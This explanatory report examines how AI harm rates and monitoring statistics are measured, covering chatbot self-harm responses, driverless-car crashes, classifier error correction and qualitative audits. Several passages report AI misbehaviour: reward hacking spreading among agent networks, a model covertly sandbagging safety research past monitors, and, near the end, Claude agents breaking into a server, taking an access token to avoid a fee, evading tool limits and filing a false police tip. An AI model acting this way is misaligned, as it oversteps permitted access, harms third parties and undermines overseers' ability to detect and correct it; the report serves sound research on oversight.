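The calculation multiplies exposure by a share of undesired responses to get the harm, then divides the harm by exposure to get the rate, so exposure cancels out. The rate for 2024 is 0.60 because the assumed share was 60% all year, and it would be the same with ten times as many conversations. Exposure affects the 2025 rate slightly, because use was growing and more of the year's conversations took place after the models had improved. With flat use, the rate would have been 0.40 instead of 0.33. The user numbers and traffic data therefore support the claim that total harm grew, but the claim that the rate fell depends almost entirely on three percentages from one developer.

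This causes a problem for the simulation, which draws harm and exposure independently. In some draws exposure is high and harm is low, so the rate falls only because of an error in the number of users. In the actual calculation, that error would have moved harm and exposure together and left the rate unchanged. To match the calculation, the simulation would have to draw exposure and the undesired share, then multiply them to get harm. If the factor-of-two uncertainty in harm already includes the factor of 1.5 for exposure, a factor of about 1.75 remains for the share, and the result becomes roughly 80% mitigating, 15% unclassifiable and 5% escalating.

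The independent draws make the fall look less certain than the inputs imply. But this is a poor reason to feel more confident about the fall, because neither version accounts for the possibility that the undesired shares do not describe real conversations.

They probably don't describe them well. The shares come from tests on "challenging" conversations, which OpenAI selected because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying them by real traffic probably makes the totals of 2.4 and 4 million too high. The shares also depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the same day, reports two other self-harm tests of the same two versions of the model:

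| Test | Failures, August 2025 | Failures, October 2025 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging self-harm and suicide conversations | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Self-harm intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |

Results for Anthropic's models vary even more. The company reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded inappropriately to 1.4% of single messages involving clear risk, but in 14% of longer test conversations.

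The evidence that responses improved is stronger than the evidence for how much they improved. All three of OpenAI's tests show improvement, and OpenAI estimates that undesired responses in real traffic fell by 65% after the October update. But the estimate for the whole period assumes that the share of undesired responses fell by 87%, from 60% to 8%. Clinicians who compared the October model with its predecessor GPT-4o found only 52% fewer undesired answers. If the share had dropped by 52% in August and stayed there, the rate for 2025 would have been about 0.43.

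The rate of harm also depends on how harm is defined. Partnership on AI (2026), a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, notes that the industry has not agreed on how to respond appropriately to a suicidal user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real chat logs from a selected group of users, including 69 messages that expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts. Chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of these messages, and discouraged it or pointed to outside help after only 56.4%. The rate of harm is therefore about 10% if harm means encouraging or facilitating self-harm, and about 44% if it means failing to discourage it or point to help. The monitoring question combines the two.

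### One developer and the whole market

Other chatbots may behave very differently from ChatGPT. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users in a suicidal crisis and hold 960 conversations with six products. A second model marked each harmful behaviour in the replies. It marked at least five in 10% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, 17% with GPT-5.5 and 36% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure was 77% for the companion app Replika, 82.5% for Grok 4.3, and between 85% and 92.5% for three characters on Character.AI.

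These figures cannot complete the estimate, because the users were simulated, a single OpenAI model did the marking, and the products are newer than those of 2024 and 2025. The threshold also matters, since 48% of GPT-5.5's conversations had at least one mark. But the figures vary so widely that one developer's share is a poor estimate of the market's. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this problem grew as OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60%.

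Could this reverse the trend? If OpenAI's test scores did describe real traffic, it would take a dramatic deterioration at other companies, because a fall from 60% to 33% on the largest product outweighs nearly everything else. But suppose that ChatGPT's true rates were a tenth as high, and that other chatbots failed in 40% of relevant conversations in both years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
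| ChatGPT's share of relevant conversations | 80% | 60% |
| ChatGPT's failure rate | 6% | 3.3% |
| Other chatbots' failure rate | 40% | 40% |
| Failure rate across the market | 12.8% | 18% |

The market's overall rate of harm could rise by 40% even if ChatGPT became safer and no other chatbot became worse, because users could move to more dangerous products. It is not known whether this has happened. When ChatGPT is combined with other products, the direction of the total rate can depend on how often ChatGPT actually fails, so inflated test scores can mislead even if they are equally inflated each year.

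### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a better case because companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, so analysts don't have to derive harm from exposure. Mengesha and colleagues compare these reports with the distance the cars drove on public roads in the US:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents with injury or property damage | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
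| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Incidents per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

The crash rate could have risen. If the cars had become more dangerous, the crash reports would have shown it whatever the mileage figures were. The self-harm rate, by contrast, would have fallen however the number of chatbot users changed. Independent draws are also a more reasonable assumption for the crashes, and the simulation gives 91% mitigating, 6.9% unclassifiable and 2.1% escalating.

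The national mileage is still an estimate. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues started from the roughly 170 million miles Waymo's cars had driven since the company began, and scaled this up using two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry. The first, 49%, is its share of miles in an industry report. The second, 68%, is its share of crash reports, which would match its share of miles only if its cars crashed as often as other companies' cars. Using 49% alone gives about 4.4 incidents per million miles in 2025, and using 68% alone gives about 7.5. Both are below the earlier year's 9.4, so the estimated rate falls with either share, even though estimating that share is the weakest step in the calculation. A fair comparison would also need to check that the cars drove on similar roads in both years.

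California requires companies that test driverless cars to report both collisions and miles driven. These reports come closest to providing a fully measured rate, and they can also be used to check directly what can be learned from public incident databases.

### Six phases of an incident type

Abraham and colleagues made that check as part of their public-health approach. Health agencies often classify an epidemic by its phase when they cannot measure it precisely, since a phase may be enough to choose a response. The researchers define six phases for a type of AI incident:

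| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, perhaps because nobody has detected any |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than deployment |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate settles at a persistently high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe effects |
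| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild |

The researchers applied the same rules to driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database and to California's mandatory collision reports. The rules assigned both series the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 and the company suspended operations, Cruise's collisions in the state's records fell almost to zero. The database's count, which is based on media reports, rose because of the coverage, so a regulator relying on it would have thought the danger was increasing.

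This mismatch is part of why Abraham and colleagues prefer expert panels to statistical models, but they did not convene a panel to test the idea. They read the incident reports themselves and picked out Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in the records in 2022 and its exit in 2023. Those dates matter, but the researchers had already analysed the state's data, and they concede that they identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. The exercise therefore shows how an expert might reason from the reports, but not that a panel without the state's data would identify the phase correctly.

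The car case also shows how easily a phase label can be applied without meeting its definition. Abraham and colleagues place driverless cars in "rapid expansion" as of February 2025 and attribute this to growing deployment, but their definition of that phase requires incidents to grow faster than deployment. For much of the period they had applied their rules to raw incident counts, because California's mileage data covered only four years. In those years, the rate per mile showed no clear trend.

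For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), nobody measures use, so the researchers estimated it from the number of stars that eight deepfake tools had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, giving older stars less weight. After adjusting 296 incidents for estimated use and for media attention, they found a lasting rise from March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. The rise remained when they varied their settings. But a star shows only that a programmer liked a tool, and one person can make thousands of fakes with it. The researchers' rules classed the later period as "endemic and mitigated", but they changed this to "unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level. Their reason is sensible, but it means that their judgment decided whether the risk counted as mitigated, which is what a policymaker would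 most want to know.

### Why misuse lacks a usable denominator

Exposure to accidents mostly comes from ordinary use, which somebody usually records. Exposure to deliberate misuse is the number of attempted attacks, and attackers do not report their failures. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms but had to abstain. Even the numerator of the rate, the count of breaches, was doubtful. In Verizon's data, recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 over a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

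Dividing recorded breaches by the number of potential targets, perhaps 1,500 to 2,500 large financial firms worldwide, only reproduces the trend in breaches, because the number of firms barely changes from year to year. Investment scams that use deepfakes present the same problem. Nearly all of the about 249 million American adults who use the internet could receive one, but nobody knows how many did.

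Even a perfect count of attempts could mislead. Suppose AI lets fraudsters send 100 million messages instead of 1 million, and the number of victims rises from 1,000 to 10,000. The rate per message falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, so this would count as "mitigating" in the grid, although ten times as many people have lost money. For a car or a chatbot, more exposure usually means more people are getting something they want, but extra scam attempts benefit only the scammers, so victims per resident is probably a better measure of harm. Counting attempts is still useful for judging how well defences work.

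### When reporting bias cancels

A trend can be right even if every count behind it is far too low. Reports are the product of exposure, the harm rate and the reporting probability, so the change in reports per unit of exposure is:

change in reported rate = change in harm rate × change in reporting probability

If the same share of harms reaches the database in both years, however small, the second factor is 1 and the bias cancels. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute figures partly for this reason, but only if the method of measurement stays the same.

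The self-harm case shows how much the estimated change in the harm rate depends on the reporting probability. Matching records in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold while estimated exposure tripled, so records per conversation doubled. If the reporting probability stayed the same, the harm rate doubled too. But the estimate from OpenAI's figures is that the harm rate fell to 0.56 of its earlier level. That is consistent with the database if the reporting probability rose about 3.6-fold (2 ÷ 0.56), which is plausible in a period of lawsuits and heavy press coverage. The fourteen matching records would be too few to show which happened even if they were a random sample.

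The same doubt applies to comparisons across the whole industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of incidents with an index of AI use and finds that use is rising substantially faster than incidents, a result that held up in extensive sensitivity tests. The incident index combines actual harms, lawsuits, and misuse that companies detected and blocked. Companies block more misuse when they look harder for it and less when they cut their moderation teams, so part of the index depends on their effort. Its trend is informative only if that effort stayed in proportion to the amount of misuse.

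The same problem affects developers' own statistics when the measurement method changes. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools keep evolving. It later reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, but a relative improvement cannot be added to the earlier series unless the two share a baseline. A developer could preserve the series by running the old and new methods on the same random sample of conversations before switching. If the old method found 80 undesired responses in the sample and the new one found 120, an analyst would know that an apparent 50% rise at the changeover came from the new method, not the model.

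## Monitoring statistics from developers

A developer has records of almost everything people do with its system, so it can produce figures such as "0.1% of conversations show X", which can reveal problems that user reports miss. The image-sharing platform Pinterest, for example, measures daily what share of views go to rule-breaking content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. But outsiders can't see the records, so they have to judge a figure by what the developer discloses about its method.

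### From conversations to a percentage

People cannot read millions of conversations, so developers usually draw a sample and have a language model classify it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this for Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic. One thing they wanted to know was how often a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. They proceeded roughly as follows:

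1. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.
2. A small, cheap model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, along with those in which the user had malicious aims.
3. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.
4. The researchers compared the models' output with human labels on a test set.
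5. They published percentages, along with summaries of groups of similar conversations that reveal nobody's text.

The larger model rated 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample, as having severe potential to distort beliefs. With that many cases, sampling error is small, and another random sample from the same week would probably give a rate between 0.072% and 0.080%.

Mistakes by the models could matter much more. The small model dropped slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that should have gone forward. The larger model's rating was within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time, which is reassuring about the scale as a whole but less so about its top level. If there were ten moderate conversations for every severe one, and the model rated one in ten of the moderate ones as severe, half of its "severe" ratings would be wrong, although each error would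 be only one level.

Human labels are also imperfect. OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies to distressed users were desirable, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Pinterest checks its model against the majority vote of three reviewers, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes but cannot resolve ambiguity in the policy.

For rare problems, a plain random sample may contain too few cases. Pinterest therefore samples items with high risk scores more often and gives each one less weight in the estimate. An item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. Dobi and colleagues found that this method raised the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. Poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the weights depend only on the known chances of selection.

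### Clio and the price of privacy

Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study conversations without having staff read them. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, and software groups similar summaries together. Another model gives each group a title and description, and Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

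Clio can reveal unexpected problems because analysts don't have to decide in advance what to look for. In one case it grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them.

To protect privacy, Clio's models have instructions to leave out personal details, and another model removes any group whose description reveals them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. Clio also drops groups with too few accounts or conversations; *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example.

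A minimum group size of 50 would hide a pattern that appears in 40 of a million sampled conversations, even though it would occur about 40,000 times in a billion. Anthropic switches off the minimum when it uses Clio to enforce its rules, so its safety staff can see patterns that a published analysis leaves out. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

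Clio also seems to work less well on the conversations that matter most for safety. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, it categorized 94% of ordinary ones correctly but only 84% of those on harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues think part of the gap arose because the models were evasive about harmful subjects, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations.

The choice of sampling unit can also change the results. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled conversations directly and sometimes sampled Claude's replies, then kept one entry per conversation. The second method favours long conversations. If harmful conversations averaged 50 replies and others averaged 10, harmful ones would appear in the sample nearly five times as often as they should.

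### What developers publish

Most safety statistics from developers count the actions they took against misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The January edition gave 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the August 2025 edition gave 690,000 for the first half of that year. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gave 1.1 million for the second half of 2024.

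Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. The page gives neither the number of active accounts nor the reasons for the bans, so a reader cannot tell whether misuse increased. A few operators may have created millions of automated accounts. The stated grounds for a ban have also widened. The August 2025 edition mentioned only violations of the usage policy, while the January 2026 edition also listed violations of the terms of service and of the rules on which regions Anthropic serves.

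In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals, up from about 4% in late 2024. The reversals show that Anthropic admitted tens of thousands of mistakes, but they don't show that 11% of all bans were mistaken. Appeals amounted to only about 3.5% of bans, and somebody running a spam network has less reason to appeal than a customer who did nothing wrong.

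Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), a separate report required by European law, covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under that Act. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their Clio analyses, so their published results do not describe how Claude behaves inside companies' products.

Estimates of how often a problem occurs are more useful for judging safety than counts of bans, but developers publish fewer of them and often omit the details needed to interpret them. For example, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or emotional reliance, but gave no sample size, margin of error or error rates for its classifiers. It did warn that small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures for such rare events.

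### When most flags are wrong

A classifier can be highly accurate and still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. Imagine a million conversations of which 1,500 (0.15%) are true cases, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity:

| | Specificity 99.99% | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.5% |
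|---|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 100 | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of all conversations flagged | 0.145% | 0.235% | 0.634% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 93% | 57% | 21% |

The harmless conversations outnumber the true cases by more than 600 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many false flags. A developer that published the flagged share without correcting it would be roughly right in the first column but would report more than four times the true figure in the last column.

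Anyone who knows both error rates can undo the distortion. The flagged share consists of true cases that the classifier caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the middle column, the formula is (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which gives back 0.15%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' output, with both error rates estimated from human-labelled examples.

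When a problem is common, correcting its measured rate for classifier errors may hardly change the result. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined add-on "skills" for AI agents, and its classifier found security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of them. Correcting for the classifier's sensitivity of 82.5% and specificity of 94.2% raised the figure to 26.5%. But if the same classifier were used to look for a rare problem, with a true prevalence of 0.15%, about 98% of its flags would be wrong.

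For rare problems, the accuracy of the correction depends mainly on how accurately specificity is estimated. Suppose that a developer has people label 2,000 harmless conversations and finds that the classifier wrongly flagged two of them. The estimated specificity is 99.9%, but with so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the false-flag rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.36%. If 0.235% of monitored conversations are flagged, the true prevalence could be anywhere from zero to about 0.25%. The top of the interval gives a negative prevalence, because it implies more false flags than total flags. Monitoring more conversations would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the 2,000 labels. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a language model to search police crash reports, likewise warns that at a prevalence near one in a thousand, uncertainty about specificity outweighs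 everything else.

Labelling 100,000 harmless conversations would narrow the range to between about 0.13% and 0.17%, but it would be very expensive. Having people check a random sample of the flags is much cheaper. If they read 1,000 flagged conversations and found that 575 were true cases, the developer could multiply the flagged share by 57.5% and divide by the sensitivity, which gives a prevalence between 0.14% and 0.16%. The developer would have to repeat the check in each period, because the share of correct flags changes with the prevalence.

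Both methods still require the classifier's sensitivity, which is harder to measure because it depends on missed cases. In the example, only about one in 6,650 unflagged conversations is a missed case, so reviewers who read a random thousand would probably find none. Pinterest's weighted sampling helps because it directs more of the labelling towards risky-looking items.

Dobi and colleagues normally report the raw share. They apply the correction when the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured level, or when their model's disagreement with human reviewers grows large enough to look like a real trend. Under the first rule, the classifier in the table with 99.99% specificity would need no correction, but the other two would.

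### What zero detections prove

When a monitor finds no cases of a problem, that result sets an upper limit on how common the problem can be. If the problem occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so with 95% confidence the true rate is at most about 3/*n*. A monitor that misses some cases effectively checks fewer conversations, so the limit rises to about 3/(*n* × sensitivity), where sensitivity is the share of cases the monitor catches.

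| Sensitivity | Upper limit after 1 million clean conversations | Cases this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 50% | 6 per million | 6,000 |
| 20% | 15 per million | 15,000 |
| 1% | 300 per million | 300,000 |

A developer that reports a million conversations without a failure has not ruled out thousands of failures across a large service, although the true number could be zero.

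Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for potential harm and also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions that went against the user's own values in 0.018%. They found none for distorted moral judgments. If their detector were perfect, finding none in 1.5 million conversations would put the rate at no more than 2 per million.

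The detector would probably miss many cases, because it could only find users who revealed the harm in the conversation. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone may regret following Claude's advice and never return to mention it. If only 1% of affected users revealed the harm, the upper limit would be 200 per million, or 0.02%. A count of zero would then not show that distorted moral judgments were rarer than the harmful actions the researchers did detect.

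When a monitor reports zero defects, that result sets no useful upper limit on the true defect rate unless the monitor's sensitivity is known. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked the work of transaction agents in production. Measured by type of defect, the model caught only about a fifth of what was there, and it reported no defects at all on one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a reader given only such a zero cannot put a limit on the true defect rate without independent human checks.

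### Clusters and changes

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the sampled conversations are independent. A simple random sample satisfies this for the period it covers, even if failures cluster, because no draw affects the next. The rule can fail badly when a developer checks conversations in bunches, because failures can cluster within them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid found that in networks of 256 AI agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

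A developer might check every agent in about 3,900 such networks, a million agents in all, and find no cheating. If either all the agents in a network cheat or none do, the developer has made only 3,900 independent observations, and the upper limit on the cheating rate rises from 3 per million to about 770 per million. Vaid's figures suggest strong dependence between agents, but less extreme than this, so the right limit for similar networks is probably somewhere in between.

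Analysts can allow for clusters in their data if they know which records belong together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to compare 65,704 pairs of reviews of 82 scientific papers. Reviews of the same paper tend to resemble one another, so the study calculated its margins of error by resampling whole papers 10,000 times. Each round also varied the model's sensitivity and specificity, so the final range included uncertainty about the model's error rates.

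Failures also cluster in time. Pinterest averages its daily estimates over a week, which would reduce the variance to a seventh if the days were independent. But a change in policy or a popular topic can push several days' estimates in the same direction. Under Dobi and colleagues' formula, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of days would make the variance of the average four times as large as it would be with independent days, and the margin of error twice as wide.

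A sample from one week cannot show what happens after the model or its users change. About 60% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a newer model could have a quite different rate. In a separate set of conversations, on which users gave feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, they found that moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, especially after May 2025. New models came out around then, but the people who chose to give feedback may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

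The classifier's error rates can change too. If the specificity in the earlier example fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, flags would rise by 43% with no change in behaviour. This could happen even if the classifier stayed the same, because a new model may write in a style that the classifier wrongly flags more often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates across several models assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on all of them. When Pinterest's figures jump, staff rerun the classifier on the same items and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the rise is real.

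### Behaviour that no detector covers

Developers estimate sensitivity from the kinds of failure they already know. A classifier that catches 90% of the cases in a test set may miss every case of a kind the set leaves out, and developers could not detect this from the correction formula or the 3/*n* rule. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly failed to detect one of its models covertly doing worse work on some safety research.

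Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material show how one detection method can miss cases that a second can find. The company sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing uploads with databases of known images, a method that cannot identify new ones. A separate classifier for new material produced another 2,018. Without the classifier, the statistics would have omitted these cases, and readers could not have detected the omission from the total.

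Anthropic also used Clio to look for gaps in its other classifiers. A model scored 500,000 conversations for how concerning they seemed, and analysts looked for groups of conversations where the scores and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but Tamkin and colleagues treated one model's scores as the truth, so the comparison could not expose errors that the model and the classifiers shared.

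Complaints from users can fill some of the gaps. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that Clio analyses all chats, whereas users report specific experiences that seemed wrong to them. A developer can add these reports to its test sets and measure whether its classifiers would have caught them. This method works poorly for a model that hides its behaviour. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that an AI system could behave differently when it detects monitoring. If it did, sensitivity measured on ordinary failures would be an overestimate.

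### What an outsider needs

An outsider can make use of a monitoring statistic only if the developer publishes enough to reconstruct its meaning and its likely error:

| What to publish | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| A definition, with borderline examples | Tell potential harm from actual harm |
| The unit and the total number of units | Turn the share into a number of cases |
| The users and products left out | Avoid applying the figure to them |
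| The dates, and the versions of the model and classifier | Judge whether two figures are comparable |
| The sample size and how the developer drew the sample | Calculate the margin of error, or the limit from a zero |
| The counts behind the sensitivity and specificity | Correct the figure and see how uncertain the correction is |
| Whether the figure is raw or corrected | Avoid correcting it twice |

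The counts matter because "99.9% specificity" could come from two errors in 2,000 conversations or from 100 in 100,000, and only the larger sample gives an estimate precise enough to correct the reported figure for a problem this rare. Sharma and colleagues provide much of what the table lists, including their dates, exclusions and classification prompts. Anthropic reports the number of bans without a total to compare it with, and OpenAI publishes estimates without the sample size or error counts.

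Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic does not disclose how many groups Clio creates, because abusers could use the number to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. Pinterest keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential. Developers also have weaker reasons. One attendee at the NIST workshops said that some organisations benefit from withholding information that would be useful to society. Another said that recording uncertainty in monitoring was "in fact, ignored".

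A regulator could overcome much of the secrecy problem by having its own staff label, under confidentiality, a random sample of the conversations a developer's classifier has flagged. Five hundred would be more than enough to distinguish a classifier whose flags are right 57% of the time from one whose flags are right 21% of the time. Checking for failures the classifier missed would take far more labels, or a sample weighted towards the conversations most likely to contain one.

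## Qualitative audits and the study of single cases

A regulator's staff can learn how often a developer's classifier is right by labelling a sample of flagged conversations. To learn why the system failed or what would stop it failing again, somebody has to look closely at particular cases in a qualitative audit.

People also use the word "audit" for two more mechanical exercises. In a compliance check, the auditor checks whether the developer has met a list of requirements, such as publishing a safety framework. In a benchmark run, testers give the system a fixed set of tasks and report a score. Both are easy to repeat because the questions and acceptable answers are set in advance. A qualitative auditor may also start with fixed questions but has to be free to pursue surprises. For example, someone writing a checklist for driverless taxis probably wouldn't have thought to ask about the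 remote worker in the Austin school-bus case.

### From choosing cases to writing a finding

A careful audit goes roughly as follows:

1. The auditor writes down the questions, and the decision that the answers will inform.
2. They choose cases by a stated rule.
3. They read the records. Sidhu and colleagues want developers to preserve both the technical context, such as an agent's actions and changes to its permissions, and the organisational context, such as design changes after release and who approved them.
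4. They interview users, staff and anyone the system harmed.
5. They reconstruct the sequence of events and list the explanations that could account for it.
6. They look for contrary cases, in which the supposed cause was present without the harm, or the harm occurred without the cause.
7. They write a finding that sets out the evidence and its limits.

Interviews matter because logs rarely contain people's reasons. A log could record that the remote worker answered "No", but only the worker could explain whether the prompt was confusing or the video unclear. Auditors also need contrary cases, because a factor present in every harmful case may appear in just as many harmless ones. If remote workers had given the same answer at a hundred other stops where the car waited correctly, the answer alone would not explain the violation.

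### How the choice of cases limits the conclusion

| How the auditor chooses | What the cases are good for | What they cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all use | Describing ordinary behaviour | Conclusions about rare failures |
| At random from known incidents | Estimating how common each cause is among them | Conclusions about incidents nobody recorded |
| The most severe | Learning how the worst harms come about | A picture of the typical failure |
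| The most puzzling | Correcting the current explanation | An estimate of how many cases it fits |
| The least monitored | Finding failures that statistics miss | A rate for the rest of the service |

A random sample of all use is unlikely to contain a rare failure, so auditors usually start from incident reports, complaints or classifier flags. They can easily miss failures that don't appear in those sources.

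An auditor can, however, learn a lot about a list of known incidents from a small random sample. Suppose that Waymo's cars illegally passed 24 school buses in Austin, and that an auditor draws four cases at random and finds that a remote worker's mistake caused all four. If only 12 of the 24 had that cause, the chance of this result would be about 4.7% ((12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21)). The auditor could therefore be fairly confident that remote workers' mistakes caused most of the 24. If Waymo had picked the four cases, the same findings would show only that such mistakes caused those four.

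The least monitored cases are easy to overlook because no statistic reveals them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when roughly 50,000 people working through outside vendors had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. An auditor who asked where the monitors were off could have found this gap, but would have had fewer records to read and so would have needed to rely more on interviews.

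### Anthropic's October 2026 investigation

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a set of cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. The cases came from tests and the company's own use of Claude, so they show what Claude can do on a live website but not how often it does so for customers. Anthropic found them in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to a Ukrainian news article, Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026).

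Anthropic sorted the behaviour into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of Claude's own web-fetching tool

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases in detail. In one, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used it to get the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and ran commands on the server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

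Anthropic concluded that most of the cases were forms of "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. This pattern would have been hard to see in a count of incidents by type, because a server break-in and an unpaid fee would go under different headings.

The best-known case does not seem to fit the pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, writing that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying anything, among other things, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and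 was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, training Claude to stop when it meets a restriction would not have prevented the tip, because no restriction applied.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was given, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by more than two months, compared with at most ten days for a stricter deadline for reporting known incidents.

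Anthropic and the police also judged the seriousness of the case differently. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than break-ins it had disclosed earlier. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The judgments are compatible because Anthropic was mainly assessing consequences, while the police were assessing the act and the delay. The tip had almost no consequences because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Since neither Claude nor Anthropic was responsible for that, the small impact of this tip is weak evidence that another would be harmless.

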